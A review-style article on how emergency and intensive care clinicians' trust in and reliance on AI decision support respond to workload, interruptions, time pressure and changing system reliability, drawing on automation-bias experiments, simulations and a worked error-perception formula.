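# Trust in AI advice in emergency and intensive care under workload and time pressure

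## Trust, reliance and the conditions of emergency care

Hospitals increasingly give emergency and intensive care staff clinical decision support, which is software that issues alerts, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. Much of the newer software uses machine learning to derive its rules from past patient records, whereas older programs applied rules that experts had written. How much doctors and nurses should rely on this advice depends on how good it is, but how much they do rely on it also depends on what they believe about it and how much else they have to do. Researchers first studied these questions with other machines. Wong, Han and colleagues (2025), in *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, date the earliest study centred on trust in automation to 1987, and much of the older evidence comes from industrial plants, ships and cockpits.

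A doctor in a crowded emergency department might have about a minute to decide whether a 58-year-old man with chest pain can go back to the waiting room. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, is inconclusive, and the blood test for heart muscle damage is still in the laboratory. A program in his electronic record rates his risk of a heart attack as low and suggests that he can go back. Meanwhile, a nurse is waiting to ask about another patient.

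### Trust and reliance

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See describe trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Later researchers have widely adopted this definition, in which the agent can be a person or a machine. Both uncertainty and vulnerability are present in the case of the man with chest pain. Nobody yet knows what is wrong with him, and if the program is mistaken, he may collapse in the waiting room and the doctor will have to answer for it.

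Trustworthiness is how well the program performs for these patients and this task, whatever anyone thinks of it. Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. It fails through overtrust, when trust exceeds what the program can do, or through undertrust, when trust falls short of it. More trust is therefore not a goal in itself. *Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Workers* states that trust has value only when the system is reliable. Lee and See also ask how closely trust follows performance. A doctor's trust has low resolution if it drops only slightly when a program gets much worse, and low temporal specificity if it drops long after the program got worse.

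Reliance is whether the doctor follows the advice, changes a decision because of it, or leaves it unread. Browne, Bakker and colleagues, in *Trust in Clinical AI*, use the word only for asking a system for a recommendation, and call following the recommendation compliance. The wider sense covers both. Automation bias is a fault of reliance in which people give automated advice too much weight. The doctor makes a commission error by sending the man back to the waiting room on the program's advice when a second look at the ECG would have shown cause for alarm. The doctor would make an omission error by never looking at the ECG because the program raised no alarm. Verification, or checking the advice against an independent source such as the ECG, the patient or a colleague, guards against both errors but takes time.

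Lee and See explain why trust and reliance can differ. Beliefs about a system produce trust, trust helps to form an intention to use the system, and that intention may or may not lead to action. Workload affects the intention, as do perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of using the system. Time pressure can also prevent someone who trusts the program and intends to consult it from doing so. A doctor might therefore follow a program they think is poor because checking its advice properly would take ten minutes and other patients are waiting, while a colleague who thinks highly of the same program might decide without opening it.

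*The Impact of Information Relevancy and Interactivity on Intensivists' Trust* (Katzburg, Roimi and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 47 critical care doctors in Israel. Each doctor was given three cases and a simulated program that predicted bacteraemia, the presence of bacteria in the blood, and the information on the screen was varied. Doctors who rated the information as more relevant reported more trust in the program. Showing them the measurements that the program weighed most heavily, which doctors do not usually use, lowered reported trust, but they agreed with the program about equally often whichever screen they saw. With only three cases per doctor, a difference in agreement would have been hard to detect. The predictions were also all accurate and the doctors had no time limit, so the experiment cannot show how they would have responded to bad advice under time pressure.

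Most of the evidence on trust comes from questionnaires. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies and found that 57 measured trust explicitly, 41 of them through participants' own reports. Fewer studies examine what clinicians do with advice.

Hoff and Bashir divide trust into three layers that change at different speeds, and Browne and colleagues apply these layers to hospitals. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust, which varies with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including workload, the difficulty of the task, and the person's mood and capacity for attention. Learned trust concerns the particular system. People form its initial part before they use the system and revise its dynamic part as they use it.

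Dispositional trust stays much the same through a shift. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* calls it "reasonably static" and lists fatigue among the factors that affect situational trust, which can therefore change between morning and evening as the department fills and the doctor tires. Dynamic learned trust can change even faster. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports an experiment in which 75 people each completed 40 trials. In each trial, they tried to recognise images they had seen earlier, received a recommendation from an automated aid and then answered again. They adjusted their trust from moment to moment, and the aid's failures affected it more than its successes did.

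Lee and See add that trust and reliance affect each other. A doctor who never uses a program learns nothing that could raise their trust in it. A doctor who relies on it heavily may watch it less closely and keep trusting it despite occasional faults, because only the errors they notice can lower their trust. As a result, two doctors who start with slightly different opinions of the same program can end up with one using it for everything and the other not using it at all.

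### Work in emergency departments and intensive care units

*Decision volume and temporal workload structure as dissociable correlates of fatigue* (Hieber, Schiessl and colleagues, 2026) followed five doctors in a German surgical intensive care unit through 38 twelve-hour day shifts and counted 17,953 decisions, an average of 472 a shift, or about one every minute and a half. Nine in ten were small, such as stopping a stable medication. The decisions came in clusters on every shift and were densest in the first half hour, during the morning handover. An AI suggestion that arrives then competes for attention with far more decisions than one that arrives at a quiet moment.

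The emergency department figures are lower, though observers may have counted different things. *Experienced cognitive load in the emergency department. A prospective study* records 1,364 decisions by 14 trainee doctors about 207 patients over 45 shifts, or about 30 per shift and between six and seven per patient. The eight doctors in *How productive emergency physicians work* each saw about one patient an hour, and the researchers had chosen them because they worked fast.

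Interruptions set emergency work apart from other medicine more clearly. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* gives averages of 9.7 interruptions an hour for emergency physicians and 3.9 for doctors in primary care. Other counts differ, partly because some observers include every distraction and others only those that stop the work. Doctors in one emergency department were interrupted 6.6 times an hour and spent 12.8% of their time on more than one task at once, according to a 2010 study summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *The impact of interruptions on clinical task completion*. Their average time on a task was 1 minute 26 seconds, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Interruptions in the ED* (2018). The minute the doctor has for the man with chest pain is therefore close to ordinary. *Evaluation of the Time Spent by Anesthetist on Clinical Tasks*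 cites a study that found 4.2 interruptions an hour in intensive care.

The amount of harm the interruptions do is less certain. Westbrook, Raban and Walter, in *Task errors by emergency physicians are associated with interruptions, multitasking, fatigue*, observed doctors at work and found more prescribing errors when they were interrupted, were multitasking or had slept poorly, but found no effect of workload itself. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* reports three experiments in which interruptions did not make diagnoses worse. The nearest match to the chest pain case is a simulation, *Accuracy Screening for ST Elevation Myocardial Infarction in a Task-switching Simulation*, in which participants looked for signs of a heart attack on ECGs while switching between tasks. They stayed accurate overall, but were less accurate for heart attacks affecting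 the lower wall of the heart and when they reported low confidence during an interruption. Klanjšek, Marin and colleagues (2026), in *Distraction-Related Phenomena in Emergency Department Work*, found 19 studies of distraction in emergency departments, only one of which examined task errors directly. Interruption and workload are also different, so an experiment that varies only one does not test the effect of the other.

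Interruptions may lower doctors' confidence even when they don't reduce accuracy. Hieber and colleagues gave doctors a written case with three treatment choices after each shift. For every ten extra interruptions during the shift, the doctors' certainty was 0.29 points lower on a five-point scale. The study included only five doctors, so this is weak evidence at most. If the effect is real, interruptions may make doctors more willing to accept an answer from someone else, or from a program.

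Doctors in these settings also make decisions with incomplete information. *Decision Fatigue in Emergency Medicine* lists this among the sources of mental strain but does not quantify it. The AI program often has incomplete information too. A risk score that appears before the blood test comes back cannot account for the result, and the doctor may not know which results the score includes.

The long, irregular hours of shift work bring poor sleep, which Westbrook and colleagues linked to prescribing errors. An effect within a single day is harder to find. Hieber and colleagues measured decision fatigue, the exhaustion that builds up from making decisions, on a scale from 10 to 50. The average rose by less than a point between morning and evening, which could be due to chance. Lasting differences between the five doctors explained 92% of the variation. Evening fatigue was higher on shifts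 with more decisions, so the pace of work may matter more than the time of day. However, the study covered only day shifts, and results could differ at night.

The last peculiarity affects learned trust most directly. Emergency staff often do not find out what happened to their patients. The man with chest pain may go to a ward, to another hospital or home, and someone else may make the final diagnosis days later. *A Patient Outcomes–Driven Feedback Platform for Emergency Medicine Clinicians* describes learning from outcomes as particularly hard in emergency medicine for similar reasons. The available figures come from emergency medical services outside the hospital. In a German survey, *The urgent need for patients' diagnoses and outcome feedback*, 47.2% of respondents often or very often wondered about the final diagnosis after taking a patient to hospital, and 95.4% would use an official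 channel to learn it. Ireland had no formal feedback system until a Dublin hospital started one in 2017. Patton and Menzies (2018), in *Feedback for pre-hospital practitioners*, report that the answer came on average 23 days after the patient arrived, and in the slowest case after 108. A doctor who learns after three weeks that a program was wrong will by then have seen its advice on many other patients.

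### The AI now in use

Several kinds of AI give advice under these conditions. Risk alerts warn that a patient may be getting worse. In their review of 140 studies, Strong and colleagues describe a system inside the electronic record that alerts staff to possible sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its evaluators tracked how often an alert led to action. Triage tools sort patients by urgency, and the review includes stroke software that researchers judged by how quickly patients left for a hospital that could treat them. Treatment recommendations propose a drug, a dose or a plan, and 26 of the reviewed studies dealt with decisions about therapy. Language models answer questions and draft text. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 25 American ambulance clinicians, names OpenEvidence, which draws its answers from the clinical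 literature, among the systems relevant to emergency work.

AI is already used in some places before the evidence supports it. In October 2026, Hieber and colleagues rated the clinical maturity of intensive care applications as low to intermediate and found no evidence yet to support routine deployment.

### Two predictions about workload

A heavy workload could increase or decrease doctors' reliance on AI advice. It could increase reliance because checking takes time. To check the advice about the man with chest pain, a doctor would have to reread the ECG, find his old records or call a cardiologist. Any of these could use up the minute available, while accepting "low risk" takes a second. As workload rises, we would therefore expect doctors to check less of the advice and follow more of it, including more of the wrong advice. Hou and colleagues cite experiments consistent with this prediction.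 People who had little time to look at a problem before the AI's suggestion appeared relied on it more, and people with enough time afterwards followed it less blindly.

The opposite prediction is that busy doctors will decide from what they already know and leave the program's advice unread, because reading it takes time and effort. Lee and See, drawing on work by Kirlik from 1993, note that operators may leave a system alone, even one they trust, because they have no time to engage it or because the effort outweighs the benefit. Hou and colleagues report that emergency staff often disregard tools that seem cumbersome or slow. Frequent false alarms can turn this into a habit known as alert fatigue.

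Measuring doctors' trust in an AI program is not enough to show whether they follow its advice. Pearson (2016) found in an experiment with 126 people that trust in automation fell as workload rose, and *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* lists a study of clinicians with the same result. Falling trust is equally consistent with a doctor ignoring the program and with a doctor doubting it but following it because there is no time for anything else.

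The way a tool presents its advice probably matters as much as the workload. A one-line risk rating that appears automatically in the patient's record takes almost no effort to read but much more to check. A program that requires a separate login and ten typed values takes considerable effort before it gives any advice. The same doctor on the same shift could accept the risk rating and never open the separate program, so a heavy workload could increase reliance on one tool and reduce use of the other.

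To distinguish between the predictions, an experiment has to vary the workload, include some wrong advice, and record whether participants opened the advice as well as whether they followed it. Agreement alone can be misleading, because a doctor may agree with a suggestion by coincidence without reading it, or agree after carefully checking that it is correct.

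## How trust responds when a system's reliability changes

The program that rated the man with chest pain as low risk may give worse advice next year than it does now. The hospital might adopt a new blood test, begin to receive older patients or change how nurses record symptoms. Such changes in patients, practice or records are called dataset shift, and they can make a model less accurate than when its developers built or tested it. Sepsis alerts have already lost accuracy after hospitals installed them. The screen looks the same when accuracy falls, so the doctor can learn of the drop only by noticing more mistakes, unless someone reports it.

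### Errors that users notice and errors they miss

A doctor who judges a program by its mistakes can count only the ones they notice, and may also count some that were not mistakes. Let *e* be the program's true error rate. Let *d* be the error detection rate, which is the share of its errors that the doctor notices, and let *f* be the share of its correct suggestions that the doctor wrongly judges to be mistaken. Then:

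perceived error rate = *e* · *d* + (1 − *e*) · *f*

The first product is the share of all suggestions that are wrong and that the doctor catches. The second is the share that are right but the doctor mistakes for errors. Wrong suggestions that the doctor misses add nothing to the perceived rate, although they are the most likely to harm patients.

In a hypothetical example, the program makes 1,000 suggestions and the doctor never takes a correct one for an error, so *f* is zero. At first the program is wrong 5% of the time and the doctor notices 80% of its errors, which means noticing 40 of 50 errors and missing 10. Later the program gets worse and the doctor, who now has more patients, checks less of its advice. The error rate rises to 10% and the detection rate falls to 30%, so the doctor notices 30 of 100 errors and misses 70. The program now seems right 97% of the time, up from 96%, even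 though its true reliability has fallen from 95% to 90%.

| Illustration, per 1,000 suggestions | *e* | *d* | *f* | Errors noticed | Errors missed | Correct suggestions doubted | Perceived error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 5% | 80% | 0% | 40 | 10 | 0 | 4% |
| Worse program, less checking | 10% | 30% | 0% | 30 | 70 | 0 | 3% |
| Same program as at the start, more doubt | 5% | 80% | 10% | 40 | 10 | 95 | 13.5% |

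When the error rate doubles, the program seems better only if the detection rate falls by more than half, which here means to below 40%. A doctor who still noticed 50% of the errors would count 50 instead of 40 and would have reason to trust the program less.

Heavy workload could reduce monitoring, and so could trust. Muir and Moray studied operators who could leave a control task to automation or do it by hand, and found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. This fits Lee and See's point that heavy reliance can keep trust high because errors go unnoticed, at least until one has consequences too obvious to miss.

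A rise in *f* lowers trust in a program even if the program has not changed. In the last row of the table, the doctor mistakes one in ten correct suggestions for an error. This might happen when a correct warning leads to early treatment, the patient never gets worse and the warning looks like a false alarm. Per thousand suggestions, the doctor then counts 95 correct ones as errors along with 40 real errors, so the program appears to be wrong 13.5% of the time. Small changes in *f* have a large effect because most suggestions are correct. With a true error rate of 5%, each percentage point added to *f* produces 9.5 more apparent errors per thousand suggestions, while each point added to *d* produces 0.5.

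The two kinds of misjudgement can also cancel out. A doctor who misses ten errors and wrongly doubts ten correct suggestions will estimate the system's error rate correctly, despite having misjudged 20 pieces of advice. This doctor's trust would look well calibrated on a questionnaire.

The formula describes what a user perceives, so it bears on trust only if trust follows perceived accuracy. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites evidence that people who underestimated a system's accuracy tended to mistrust it, while those who overestimated it tended to trust it. It also cites a finding that explanations with little meaning for users can lead them to underestimate accuracy. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites work in which people adjusted their trust according to what they had expected of a system as well as whether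 it was right. The same 40 noticed errors may therefore reduce trust more in a department that expected none.

### Experiments in which reliability changed

In 1992, Lee and Moray published an experiment in which people ran a semi-automatic pasteurisation plant. Participants' trust rose steadily while the system worked at 75% to 80% efficiency, fell when a fault occurred and recovered soon afterwards. Lee and Moray used these measurements to build a "trust transfer function", an equation that describes how trust changes over time in response to events. They also proposed that operators choose between automatic and manual control by weighing their trust in the automation against their confidence in themselves. Plant operators can usually see within minutes that something has gone wrong, which makes it easier for them than for emergency doctors to adjust their trust.

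Smaller declines in reliability can leave trust unchanged. Yu and colleagues (2017) gave participants 30 trials with a perfect aid, then blocks of 30 trials in which it was 90%, 80% or 70% reliable, in random order. Trust declined steadily in the 70% block but not in the other two.

Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) followed trust more closely as reliability rose or fell over 300 trials. Their 98 participants, most of them students at a Canadian university, played geologists classifying soil samples by colour in an online task. On each trial, an automated aid recommended "blue" or "orange", and then an image made of blue and orange squares appeared for 1.2 seconds. The choice was hard because one colour outnumbered the other by only 51 to 49. For 53 participants, the aid's reliability rose from 50% to 100%, by ten percentage points every 50 trials. For the other 45, it fell from 100% to 50%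 in the same steps. Participants knew that the aid's accuracy might vary from place to place, but they were not told whether an answer was right. They rated their trust and their self-confidence from 0 to 100 after every tenth trial.

In the group whose aid got worse, trust rose slightly during the first block, when the aid was always correct, and then declined after a delay as reliability fell. In the group whose aid improved, trust went down over the experiment and did not rise even in the last block, when every recommendation was correct. Yet this group's answers became more accurate as the aid improved, which suggests that they followed it on at least some trials while reporting less and less trust in it. The researchers did not measure reliance directly, because participants saw the recommendation before forming their own opinion.

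The aid in the first experiment began at 50% reliability, no better than chance on a two-way choice, and this poor start may have permanently put participants off it. Rittenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 49 new participants began with a 70% reliable aid that reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose for four blocks and then levelled off. The researchers recruited this group separately instead of randomly assigning people to the two starting levels, so other differences between the groups may have contributed. Trust matched the aid's reliability better in the new group, but participants still did not use the aid better. Their accuracy stayed between 80% and 85%, even in the three blocks in which they could have scored 100% by accepting every recommendation.

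In both experiments, reliability affected trust more strongly when participants were more confident in their own ability. Rittenberg and colleagues suggest that confident participants may have felt better able to assess the aid. The formula illustrates why this could matter. Without feedback, a participant could judge the aid only against their own impression of the image. Suppose this impression is right 70% of the time, whether or not the aid is right. The participant then disagrees with 70% of the aid's wrong recommendations and 30% of its correct ones, so *d* is 70% and *f* is 30%. An aid that is right half the time seems wrong on 50% of trials, and a perfect aid still seems wrong on 30%, so an improvement of 50 percentage points looks like one of 20. A participant who can only guess disagrees with every aid half the time and so cannot tell a good aid from a bad one.

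This calculation fits the result if the confident participants were also the more accurate ones. It cannot explain why trust fell as the aid improved, since even poor judges of its accuracy should have noticed some improvement. More likely, people dismissed the aid early and stopped paying attention to how often it was right. If a hospital installs a weak program and improves it later, its staff might also fail to notice the improvement.

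Feedback helps people estimate a system's reliability, but their estimates take time to become accurate. *Human Behavioral Response to Fluctuating Automation Reliability* reports two experiments in which participants classified ships with the help of an automated adviser. After each ship, they saw the correct answer and then estimated how likely the adviser was to be right next time. In one experiment, its reliability switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships. In the other, it dropped from 90% to 70%, 50% or 30% for 40 ships and then returned to 90%. Participants' estimates lagged behind these changes, and they still underestimated the adviser after its reliability recovered. They accepted its advice more often when they thought it more reliable than themselves. After a period of low reliability, however, their estimates no longer predicted well whether they would accept its advice.

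A simple rule from learning research describes this kind of lag. After each suggestion, the user moves their estimate of the system's reliability part of the way towards what just happened:

new estimate = old estimate + *α* · (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 100% if the suggestion was right and 0% if it was wrong, and *α* is the speed of learning. With *α* at 0.1, a user who thinks a program is 95% reliable and sees one error lowers the estimate to 85.5%. It then takes about ten correct suggestions in a row to bring the estimate back to 95%. A failure changes the estimate more than a success does, even though the user applies the same rule to both, because a success is close to what the user already expected. An error that the user does not notice counts as a success and raises the estimate.

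Researchers later compared several such rules using the judgements of 240 people who had classified ships in this way. The rule that fitted best combined slow learning with fast learning that takes over after a large surprise. People differed considerably, so two doctors who see the same errors may change their minds at different speeds.

Reliance can be even less responsive than trust to changes in a system's reliability. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) cites two earlier studies as evidence that an aid's reliability can change without a matching change in how much people trust or depend on it. In one of Lu and Yin's experiments, 466 online workers received advice from a model while predicting whether people at a speed-dating event would want to meet again. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in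 Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that workers agreed with the model 64.2% of the time when it was designed to be 50% accurate, and only 66.4% of the time when it was designed to be 80% accurate.

If people follow right and wrong advice equally often, as Tajima assumes, these figures mean that workers followed wrong advice in about 32% of decisions with the poor model and 13% with the better one. Almost all of the difference comes from the models rather than the workers' caution. The response was stronger in a larger set of experiments that Tajima also used, where agreement rose from about 75% to 82% when researchers told participants that the model was 95% accurate instead of 60%. A stated accuracy is easier to act on than one that people have to work out for themselves. Lu and Yin found that people who receive little feedback turn to rules of thumb that can lead them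 to rely on a system too much or too little.

### Two computer simulations

Simulations can track trust under conditions that no hospital would allow, but their results depend on the modeller's choices. Two recent simulations seem to conflict. In one, people trusted the least reliable machine most, and in the other, trust fell as the work became heavier and more difficult.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) simulated teams of five people and five robots that shared a stream of tasks for about 33 simulated hours. Each simulated person had a trust level from 0 to 100 that changed as robots succeeded, failed and sent messages about their work. Kalluri ran five scenarios 50 times each. The unreliable robots (40% reliability) ended with the highest mean trust, 73.2, although their teams completed only 33% of tasks successfully. Kalluri interprets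 this as dangerous overtrust that persists despite repeated failure.

The settings explain most of this result. Kalluri set initial trust at 70 in the scenario with unreliable robots, at 20 in the scenario about recovering from earlier bad experiences, and at 50 in the other three.

| Scenario in Kalluri's model | Robot reliability | Trust at the start | Mean trust at the end | Change | Tasks successful |
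|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable robot | 40% | 70 | 73.2 | +3.2 | 33.4% |
| Baseline | 70% | 50 | 58.6 | +8.6 | 50.8% |
| High workload | 70% | 50 | 61.4 | +11.4 | 50.9% |
| Optimal | 82% | 50 | 62.6 | +12.6 | 57.0% |
| Trust recovery | 90% | 20 | 38.2 | +18.2 | 63.8% |

Trust grew most for the most reliable robots and least for the unreliable ones, which finished with the most trust because they began with the most. Starting points may exaggerate this pattern, since trust that begins at 20 has more room to grow than trust that begins at 70, and the scenarios also differed in how openly the robots communicated. But when Kalluri varied only reliability, trust rose with it, with a correlation of 0.59. This figure is not wholly independent evidence, because Kalluri had set the speed at which trust grows to match an earlier meta-analysis, which found a correlation of 0.60.

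The trust gained by robots with a reliability of 40% is still odd, because the model's settings make failures reduce trust at a higher rate (2.0) than successes build it (1.5). On outcomes alone, such a robot should lose trust. Trust probably rose because other processes in the model also build it, including the robots' status messages, which affected trust more than anything except reliability. The simulation therefore shows that high initial trust can survive poor performance if something else keeps supporting it. It cannot show trust rising as reliability falls, because each robot's reliability stayed the same throughout a run.

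Shamszare and colleagues (2025) modelled clinicians' trust in AI as a function of their expertise and workload, the patient's outcome, the difficulty of the diagnosis and the accuracy of the AI. In their simulation, trust fell as workload and difficulty rose. However, the modeller has to choose whether workload raises or lowers trust before running a simulation of this type, so the decline is largely a consequence of that choice. Such a model is useful for working out how several influences combine over time, but only observations of people can establish whether busy clinicians trust AI less. Pearson's experiment, in which trust also fell as workload rose, is better evidence, although its participants were not treating patients.

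Trust ended slightly higher in Kalluri's high-workload scenario than in the baseline, but the increase may have nothing to do with workload. The scenario doubled the initial number of tasks from 30 to 60 and cut the robots' autonomy from 70% to 30%. It also doubled the share of tasks that required people and robots to work together, which raises trust in this model. The increase is not evidence against Shamszare and colleagues, because the two simulations start from different assumptions and do not test each other's conclusions.

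### Evidence from clinical cases

No known clinical study has shown staff trusting a tool more while it was becoming less reliable. The evidence that this can happen comes from laboratory tasks, simulations, and calculations like the one above. To show it directly, a study would have to measure trust repeatedly while the tool's true error rate changed, and record which errors the staff noticed. Experiments with AI-written text have measured how many errors emergency doctors catch, but a single session cannot show a change over months. Strong and colleagues found that most studies in their review measured short-term task performance, and they call for longer evaluations.

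The nearest clinical evidence comes from an online pilot experiment reported in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026). Fifty-nine nurses and nine physicians read 21 short fictional cases in sequence, each with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. The first four recommendations were correct, but 11 of the remaining 17 were deliberately wrong, including the fifth and sixth. For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation, rated their trust on a seven-point scale, and then learned whether the recommendation had been right.

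Participants' trust fell before they received any feedback about an error. Half of them saw one series of cases and half saw another. In the first series, mean trust rose from 5.04 to 5.38 over the four correct recommendations, then fell to 3.56 at the first wrong one, which participants rated before learning that it was wrong. Trust dropped similarly in the second series. Across all cases, participants trusted wrong recommendations 0.77 points less than correct ones, after adjustment for other factors.

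Their decisions separated correct from incorrect advice much less well. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). If a rejection counts as a judgement that the AI was mistaken, *d* was 50% and *f* was 16%. Participants treated the AI as wrong in 34% of cases, but it was wrong in 52%. This comparison is rough, because people may accept advice they doubt. Still, participants overestimated the AI's accuracy despite getting feedback after every case, which emergency staff seldom receive.

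Over the 21 cases, trust declined by about 0.06 points per case in the series without a time limit, ending at 3.21. In the series with a limit of 45 seconds per case, it showed no clear trend and ended at 4.32. The experiment cannot show whether time pressure protected trust from the effect of errors, because the two series also contained different cases and, later on, had errors at different points. In 50 instances, time ran out before the participant decided, and the researchers counted these as rejections. Without these instances, participants accepted 52% of wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of correct ones.

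The gap in trust between correct and wrong recommendations was wider among participants with more than ten years' experience and among those with more self-confidence, and narrower in cases that participants found difficult. Reliability also mattered more to confident participants in the study by Rittenberg and colleagues. Choudhury and colleagues regard their comparisons as exploratory because the sample was small. The task was also unusual for most participants, as nurses do not normally make diagnoses on their own. The cases were drafted from a 2010 textbook and checked by one physician. If the pattern holds in practice, clinicians will be worst at telling good advice from bad in difficult cases, where they most need help.

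Participants also trusted recommendations less overall, by about half a point, when they thought the case was hard to diagnose. Patton and colleagues cite laboratory evidence of the opposite effect, with trust in automation increasing as tasks get harder. Both findings could be true, because people may turn to a machine when a task exceeds their own abilities but the machine seems unaffected, and may doubt it when the information is so unclear that any answer looks uncertain.

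Trust can vary even when accuracy stays the same, as a small experiment in a simulated emergency department showed. In *Assessing Patient Trust in Automation in Health Care Systems*, Nare and Jurewicz (2024) asked 12 people, only one of whom worked in medicine, to play patients with possible heart attacks. Participants reported symptoms from a script and received a rating of high, medium or low risk from a tablet, from a researcher acting as the clinician, or from the tablet with the researcher's confirmation. The rating was always correct, although participants had heard it might be wrong. They trusted it more when the case was severe. With the tablet alone, mean trust on a ten-point scale was 8.58 for high risk and 6.91 for medium risk.

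Severity probably doesn't explain the difference, because low-risk cases scored 8.08, also above the medium ones, and across all three ways of delivering the rating only the difference between high and medium risk was statistically clear. Nare and Jurewicz point out that the severe case had classic signs of a heart attack, such as severe chest pain and shortness of breath, whereas the mild chest discomfort in the medium case could have been heartburn. Participants therefore had more reason to doubt the "medium" rating. In the formula, an ambiguous case may raise *f* even for a tool that makes no errors. Confirmation by a person raised mean trust across the three risk levels from 7.86 to 9.08.

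By contrast, clinicians in one survey were less willing to trust AI recommendations for sicker or undiagnosed patients. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 staff at an American hospital group, most of them from intensive care and emergency departments. For stable ward patients, 75% said they would trust AI recommendations, compared with 47% for ward patients who were getting worse, and 44% each for critically ill patients and emergency patients without a diagnosis. Strong distrust rose from 2% for stable patients to 12% for the critically ill. The situations were hypothetical, and 61% of respondents had never used AI in clinical practice.

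The survey and the cardiac experiment differ too much to compare directly, but ambiguity may partly explain both results. An emergency patient's condition is ambiguous until it is diagnosed, while staff usually already understand what is wrong with a stable patient. Clinicians are also responsible for wrong decisions, and more can go wrong with a critically ill patient. Reported trust in a program could therefore fall during a week of unusually sick or puzzling patients, even if the program performed as well as it had the week before.

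## Workload and time pressure in prescribing and pathology experiments

A busy week could also change what staff do with a program's advice, whatever they think of it. Two research programmes, neither set in an emergency department, have tested this by putting people under pressure, giving them some wrong advice and recording their decisions. In one, medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system, and in the other, pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples, judged images on a website.

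### Prescribing with correct and incorrect alerts

Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 students in the last two years of Australian medical degrees to prescribe for nine fictional patients. Each case gave a short history and a list of drugs. One drug on each list was unsafe for that patient, and the students had to leave it out and prescribe the rest. A pharmacist rated one of the nine dangers as potentially lethal, five as serious and three as significant. At any point the students could open a standard drug handbook inside the system, which contained the information they needed to identify the unsafe drug.

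Three of the nine cases had no alerts. In another three, a correct alert flagged the unsafe drug. In the last three, the system failed to flag the unsafe drug and flagged a safe one instead. Prescribing the unsafe drug was an omission error, and leaving out the safe one was a commission error. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check them in the handbook. In fact, the alerts were wrong in half of the cases that had them.

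Each group of three contained a simple case with three drugs, a simple case with an interruption and a complex case with eight drugs. The interruption came while the student was reading about a drug. To continue, the student had to find three pieces of information, keep them in mind and calculate a dose.

| Type of case | Omission errors: no alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts | Commission errors: no alerts | Correct alerts | Incorrect alerts |
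|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 7.5% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 4.2% | 69.2% |
| Simple, interrupted | 54.8% | 8.2% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 1.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 9.2% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 64.2% |
| All cases | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Students missed the unsafe drug about half the time without alerts, 8.3% of the time with correct alerts, and 77.8% of the time with incorrect alerts. Incorrect alerts also led them to withhold a safe drug in almost two thirds of cases.

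Neither interruptions nor complexity had a statistically clear effect on either type of error when the alerts were wrong. Interrupted students missed the unsafe drug just as often as uninterrupted ones and obeyed somewhat fewer false alerts, though that difference could be due to chance. Interruptions also did no measurable harm in the three diagnostic experiments described earlier.

However, several features of the experiment may have hidden an effect. The students had no time limit, and their half-finished orders stayed on the screen, so they could pick up where they had left off. They missed nearly half of the unsafe drugs even in simple cases without alerts, which suggests that the complex cases were not much harder. The researchers recruited enough students to detect a difference of 25% or more between incorrect alerts and no alerts, so they could have missed a smaller effect of interruptions.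 Students who never opened the drug information did not trigger the interruption. The researchers left these 62 cases out of the comparison, so the result does not cover students who did no checking.

We can use the error rates to estimate roughly how often alerts must be correct to do more good than harm. If a share *p* of alerts is correct and students respond as they did here, they will miss the unsafe drug in 8.3% · *p* + 77.8% · (1 − *p*) of cases. They missed it in 49.1% of cases without alerts, so alerts reduce misses if *p* exceeds about 41%. If withholding a safe drug counts as equally bad, the break-even point rises to about 67%. The estimate assumes that people respond the same way however accurate the alerts are, which may be wrong. Lyell and colleagues cite evidence that automation bias is more common with highly accurate automation, so users of a better system may catch a smaller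 share of its errors.

### Mental effort and verification

*Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera, 2019) reports that a second analysis of the experiment, published in 2018, found less cognitive load among students who made omission errors, by missing unsafe drugs, than among students who caught them. For commission errors there was no difference. If a heavy load caused automation bias, the students who made errors should have found the work most taxing. The measure was not simply insensitive, because it showed that students found complex cases more demanding than simple ones.

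This seems to conflict with Lyell and Coiera's review *Automation bias and verification complexity* (2017), which linked automation bias to the cognitive load of a decision and suggested reducing that load as a remedy. But cognitive load can mean either how much a task demands or how much effort a person puts into it. A student who sees no alert and assumes that all is well puts in little effort, but that would be a result of relying on the alerts, not evidence that a light workload makes people careless. A doctor with too many patients could face high demands and still put little effort into each decision.

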